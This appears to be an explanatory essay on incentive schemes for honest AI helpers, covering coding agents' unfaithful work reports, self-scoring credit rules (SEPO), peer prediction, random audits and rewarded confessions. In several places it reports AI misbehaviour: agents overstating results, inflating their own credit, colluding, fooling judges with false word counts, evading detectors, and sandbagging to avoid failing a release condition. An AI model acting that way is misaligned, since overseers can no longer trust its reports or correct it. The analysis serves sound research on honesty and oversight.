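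Real software projects show a different mix of false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when.

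In one case, a program was failing because some database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now be there. The new code threw away every instruction it was supposed to run, so the user saw the same errors as before. The agent had done the work it described, but the work had made no difference. A designer who checks only whether an agent did something will miss claims like this. (Invented actions may be more common than 3.8% suggests, because users can challenge only what they notice.)

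Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause some of this, if graders reward a convincing report without checking the work behind it. If so, designers have reason to be cautious about using agents' reports in the reward itself.

### Agents that score themselves and each other

Li and colleagues tried exactly this with Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization (SEPO), a cheaper alternative to their CCPO method that needs no solo answers. Call the Thinker A and the Solver B. Each agent scores both itself and its partner, and SEPO combines the scores:

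s_A = η · (A's score for itself) + (1 − η) · (B's score for A)

s_B = η · (B's score for itself) + (1 − η) · (A's score for B)

Here η sets how much self-assessment counts. A's weight is w_A = s_A / (s_A + s_B), leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A separate program checks the answer, and A's reward is then

1 + 0.2 · bonus if the answer is right, and −1 − 0.2 · bonus if it is wrong.

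In the simplest version, the bonus is w_A, so an agent that claims more of the credit for a right answer also takes more of the blame for a wrong one.

A can raise its weight by scoring itself higher or B lower. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5, η is one half, and every honest score is 3.

| A's score for itself | A's score for B | s_A | s_B | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
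| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |

Taking 2 points from B helps A slightly more than adding 2 points to its own score.

Whether a higher weight pays depends on q, the chance that the answer is right. A's expected reward is

q(1 + 0.2w_A) − (1 − q)(1 + 0.2w_A) = (2q − 1)(1 + 0.2w_A).

Raising the weight by Δ therefore changes the expected reward by 0.2(2q − 1)Δ. On problems the team solves 90% of the time, A gains 0.027 by moving from the first row of the table to the last. On problems it solves 20% of the time, the same move loses 0.02, so A does better by claiming less credit for itself and giving more to B. An agent that can tell whether a particular answer is right does better still by claiming credit for right answers and blaming others for wrong ones.

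The coefficient of 0.2 keeps these gains small. A weight lies between 0 and 1, so the scores can change A's reward by at most 0.2. A right answer earns at least 2 more than a wrong one, so no agent would spoil an answer to improve its scores.

Li and colleagues also describe *group centring*, in which the bonus is A's weight minus its average weight over several attempts at the same problem. If A inflates its scores by the same amount every time, its average weight rises equally and A gains nothing. But A still gains by inflating its scores more in one attempt than in the others, and training compares the attempts with each other.

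Training can also undo the cap. GSPO, the algorithm used with SEPO, subtracts the average reward of the attempts at a problem and divides by their spread. Suppose all four attempts are right, and in one of them A uses the scores from the last row of the table. That attempt's reward is only 0.03 higher than the others, but after the division it is reinforced as strongly as the only right answer among four attempts would be. If training reinforces the scores along with the rest of the text, A learns to inflate them. Dividing by a fixed number instead would keep the effect small.

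Collusion achieves little here because the two weights always add up to 1. If A and B praise each other, or if each praises itself and marks the other down, both get a weight of 0.5. The scores then carry no information, and SEPO works like a shared reward. Two copies of one model with the same habits may well produce such scores without colluding.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a shared reward and then with SEPO. The first two teams used the same model in both roles.

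| Team | MATH500 | AIME25 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.8, 59.2 | 6.7, 6.7 | 42.5, 35.0 | 46.2, 46.5 | 16.2, 16.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 87.0, 87.0 | 30.0, 30.0 | 82.5, 85.0 | 73.3, 73.3 | 27.9, 26.5 |
| OLMo3-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.2, 87.4 | 33.3, 33.3 | 72.5, 82.5 | 69.1, 69.1 | 27.9, 25.4 |

SEPO did better in six of the 15 comparisons, equally well in six and worse in three. The average gain was about a quarter of a point. The largest gain was four problems and the largest loss was three, both on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. With only one training run per team and method, these results are too weak to show that the scores helped, and they can't show whether the scores were honest.

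### Shares that ignore one's own report

A helper has no selfish reason to exaggerate if its report cannot change its own share. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) presents rules with this property. Each helper reports only how the *others* compare, for example that B deserves twice as much as C. The rules must also respect consensus, which means choosing a division that agrees with all the reports if one exists.

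With three helpers, only one rule does all this. It gives A the fraction

1 / (1 + c + b),

where c is how much C deserves relative to A, according to B, and b is how much B deserves relative to A, according to C. The shares of B and C follow the same pattern. No other rule works because there is always some report A could have made that would agree with the other two. Consensus fixes A's share in that case, and since A's report makes no difference to A's share, it fixes the share in every case.

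Suppose the benefit is 10, and the helpers all believe that A, B and C deserve 5, 3 and 2. B reports that C deserves 0.4 times as much as A, and C reports that B deserves 0.6 times as much as A. A receives 10/(1 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 5. The table shows what happens when some helpers lie.

| Reports | A | B | C | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B says that A and C deserve the same | 3.85 | 3 | 2.86 | 0.30 |
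| B says C deserves twice as much as A, and C says B does | 2 | 4.62 | 3.33 | 0.05 |

In the second row, B's lie makes A lose more than a point and gains B nothing. In the last row, B and C have agreed to vouch for each other, and together they gain almost 3 points while A loses points. The rule removes an agent's motive to lie for itself, but two agents can still gain by lying for each other.

With three helpers, some of the benefit is left over whenever the reports conflict. The designer can't simply scale the shares up to use it, because each helper's report would then affect its own share. With four or more helpers, de Clippel and colleagues can pay out exactly the whole benefit:

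1. Split the benefit into as many equal parts as there are helpers, and assign each part to a different helper.
2. To divide D's part, ignore D's report and work out the shares of the others from the remaining reports. If two helpers have compared the same pair, combine their figures, for example by averaging.
3. Give D whatever is left of that part.
4. Do the same for every other part, and add up what each helper receives.

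D's report changes neither what is left of D's own part nor D's share of the other parts. Suppose four helpers, A, B, C and D, deserve 4, 3, 2 and 1, and D falsely reports that A deserves only 2. With simple averages, A receives 3.32, B 3.41, C 2.28 and D 1.00. The payments still add up to 10 and D gains nothing, but B now gets more than A.

The method needs helpers who can see one another's work. It still works if they can't see all of it, as long as at least two other helpers can compare each pair. Because it distributes exactly the total, it doesn't solve Holmström's problem of hidden effort. Copies of one model could also shift the shares without colluding, if they all overrate the kind of work they do.

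### Paying witnesses to predict each other

A helper whose report cannot affect its pay has no reason to lie or to take care over the report. *Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each witness according to how well its report predicts another witness's, so the designer doesn't have to find out the truth.

Suppose B and C each inspect the dose that A delivers. The dose is good on 95% of days, and each witness independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. Paying B whenever its report matches C's would give B a reason to report a good dose even when it judges the dose to be bad. On such a day, the dose is still 68% likely to be good, and C will report a good dose with a probability of 64%.

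Peer prediction turns B's report into a forecast instead. If B reports a good dose, the forecast is a 90% chance that C will do the same. If B reports a bad one, the forecast is 64%. B then receives

1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 if C reports a good dose and 0 otherwise. This formula pays most, on average, for the most accurate forecast. On a day when B thinks the dose is bad, an honest report earns 0.77 on average and a false one earns 0.71. The designer can multiply both figures if the difference is too small to justify a careful inspection.

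Collusion ruins the scheme. If B and C agree to report a good dose every day, each earns 0.99, compared with an average of 0.89 for honest reports. A would also have a reason to join, since B and C would report a good dose whatever A delivered. If B and C are copies of one model, the scheme can fail without any agreement between them. The same confident wording from A may convince both, so they make the same mistakes and the formula rewards them for matching.

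### Random audits

The designer can instead check a random sample of claims against the facts. Suppose a false claim gains a helper g, the designer audits a fraction a of claims, and an audit detects a false claim with probability d. A helper caught lying loses the gain and pays a penalty p. A false claim then has an expected value of (1 − ad)g − ad·p, which is negative when

p > g(1 − ad)/(ad).

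The detection rate matters because audits make mistakes. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on the language model GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as false or unsupported. The same model with only a one-line request to look for such claims caught 60%. For a false claim worth 10, the penalty must be more than the following:

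| Share of claims audited | Every false claim caught | 87% caught | 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 10% | 90 | 105 | 157 |
| 1% | 990 | 1,140 | 1,660 |

These heavy penalties are necessary when A could earn nothing honestly, for example because B had already met the need. If A could have earned 9 by actually bringing the medicine, the penalty only has to make lying worse for A than working. When 10% of claims are audited and audits detect 87% of false ones, a penalty of 1.5 is then enough, instead of 105.

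Honest helpers would sometimes be fined too, because the detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of accurate claims. If the designer sets the lowest penalty that deters lying, a helper who honestly claims 10 loses about 0.26 on average, whatever share of claims the designer audits. But if the designer audits 10% of claims, that loss comes as a fine of 105, plus the lost payment of 10, about once in every 450 honest claims. This is tolerable for a program that learns to maximise its average reward, but probably not for a person. A designer who pays people should therefore have someone confirm each alarm before issuing a fine.

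An audit can use a record of the work to test whether A made the delivery, but testing whether the delivery mattered requires replay or an experiment. Auditing only one decision in ten cuts the work of replaying to a tenth. The 87% figure also comes from agents that were not trying to evade this detector. If the detector's output became part of their reward, they might learn to write reports that evade it.

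Heavy penalties make bribing the auditor more tempting, because a liar who stands to lose 115 would pay up to that amount to have the auditor ignore the lie. An auditor that is a copy of the claimant may miss the lie without being bribed, since it is likely to overlook the same errors. If this lowered the detection rate from 87% to 30%, the penalty needed when 10% of claims are audited would rise from 105 to 323. The designer can measure the actual detection rate by planting false claims and counting how many the auditor finds.

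### Rewarding an honest confession separately

Another approach is to reward honesty about the work separately from the work itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report, called a *confession*, after its answer. The confession lists what the instructions required, whether the answer met each requirement, and any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

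*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can get more reward by confessing honestly, even if the judge of its confession can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it gets more reward on average by tricking them. When it is then asked to confess, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission is easy to prove, because the model can point to the lines that tricked the tests. As long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing.

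In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of exact lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at spotting wrong answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just violations, so if the model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little computing power and data.

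Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused and did not realise that it had done anything wrong. Confessions should therefore work best for claims that the helper knows to be false. A can admit to having stayed at home, but has nothing to confess if A delivered a dose without knowing that B's had already arrived. A model may also admit what it did but leave out why. Barak and colleagues found that, after further training, confessions improved in most of their tests but seemed to get worse in one about deliberately poor performance. In that test, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid failing a condition for its release.

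The two rewards are hard to keep separate when they are paid in money. Suppose A falsely claimed a delivery and received 10, and an honest confession earns 2. If the designer takes back the 10 after a confession, A is better off keeping quiet, unless an audit is likely to catch the lie. If the designer lets A keep the 10, A has been paid for nothing and may lie again. In training, the designer can leave the reward in place and use the confessions to find flaws in the scoring. With real helpers, the designer could waive the penalty, but not the repayment, for anyone who confesses before an audit. If audits make lying unprofitable, even a small reward for honest reports would then favour confessing. Helpers who truthfully report that they did the job must be able to earn the same reward, or some would make false claims just to collect it by confessing.

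Two helpers who fake a delivery together would find it hard to keep each other quiet, because each earns the honesty reward by confessing, whatever the other does. But if one helper's confession exposes the other to a penalty, the other would have a reason to bribe it to stay silent. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in having the model that did the work also write the confession, because it may have access to its own internal reasoning. But if another copy of that model judges the confession, the two may share the same mistaken idea of what counts as help, and neither would recognize that there was anything to confess.
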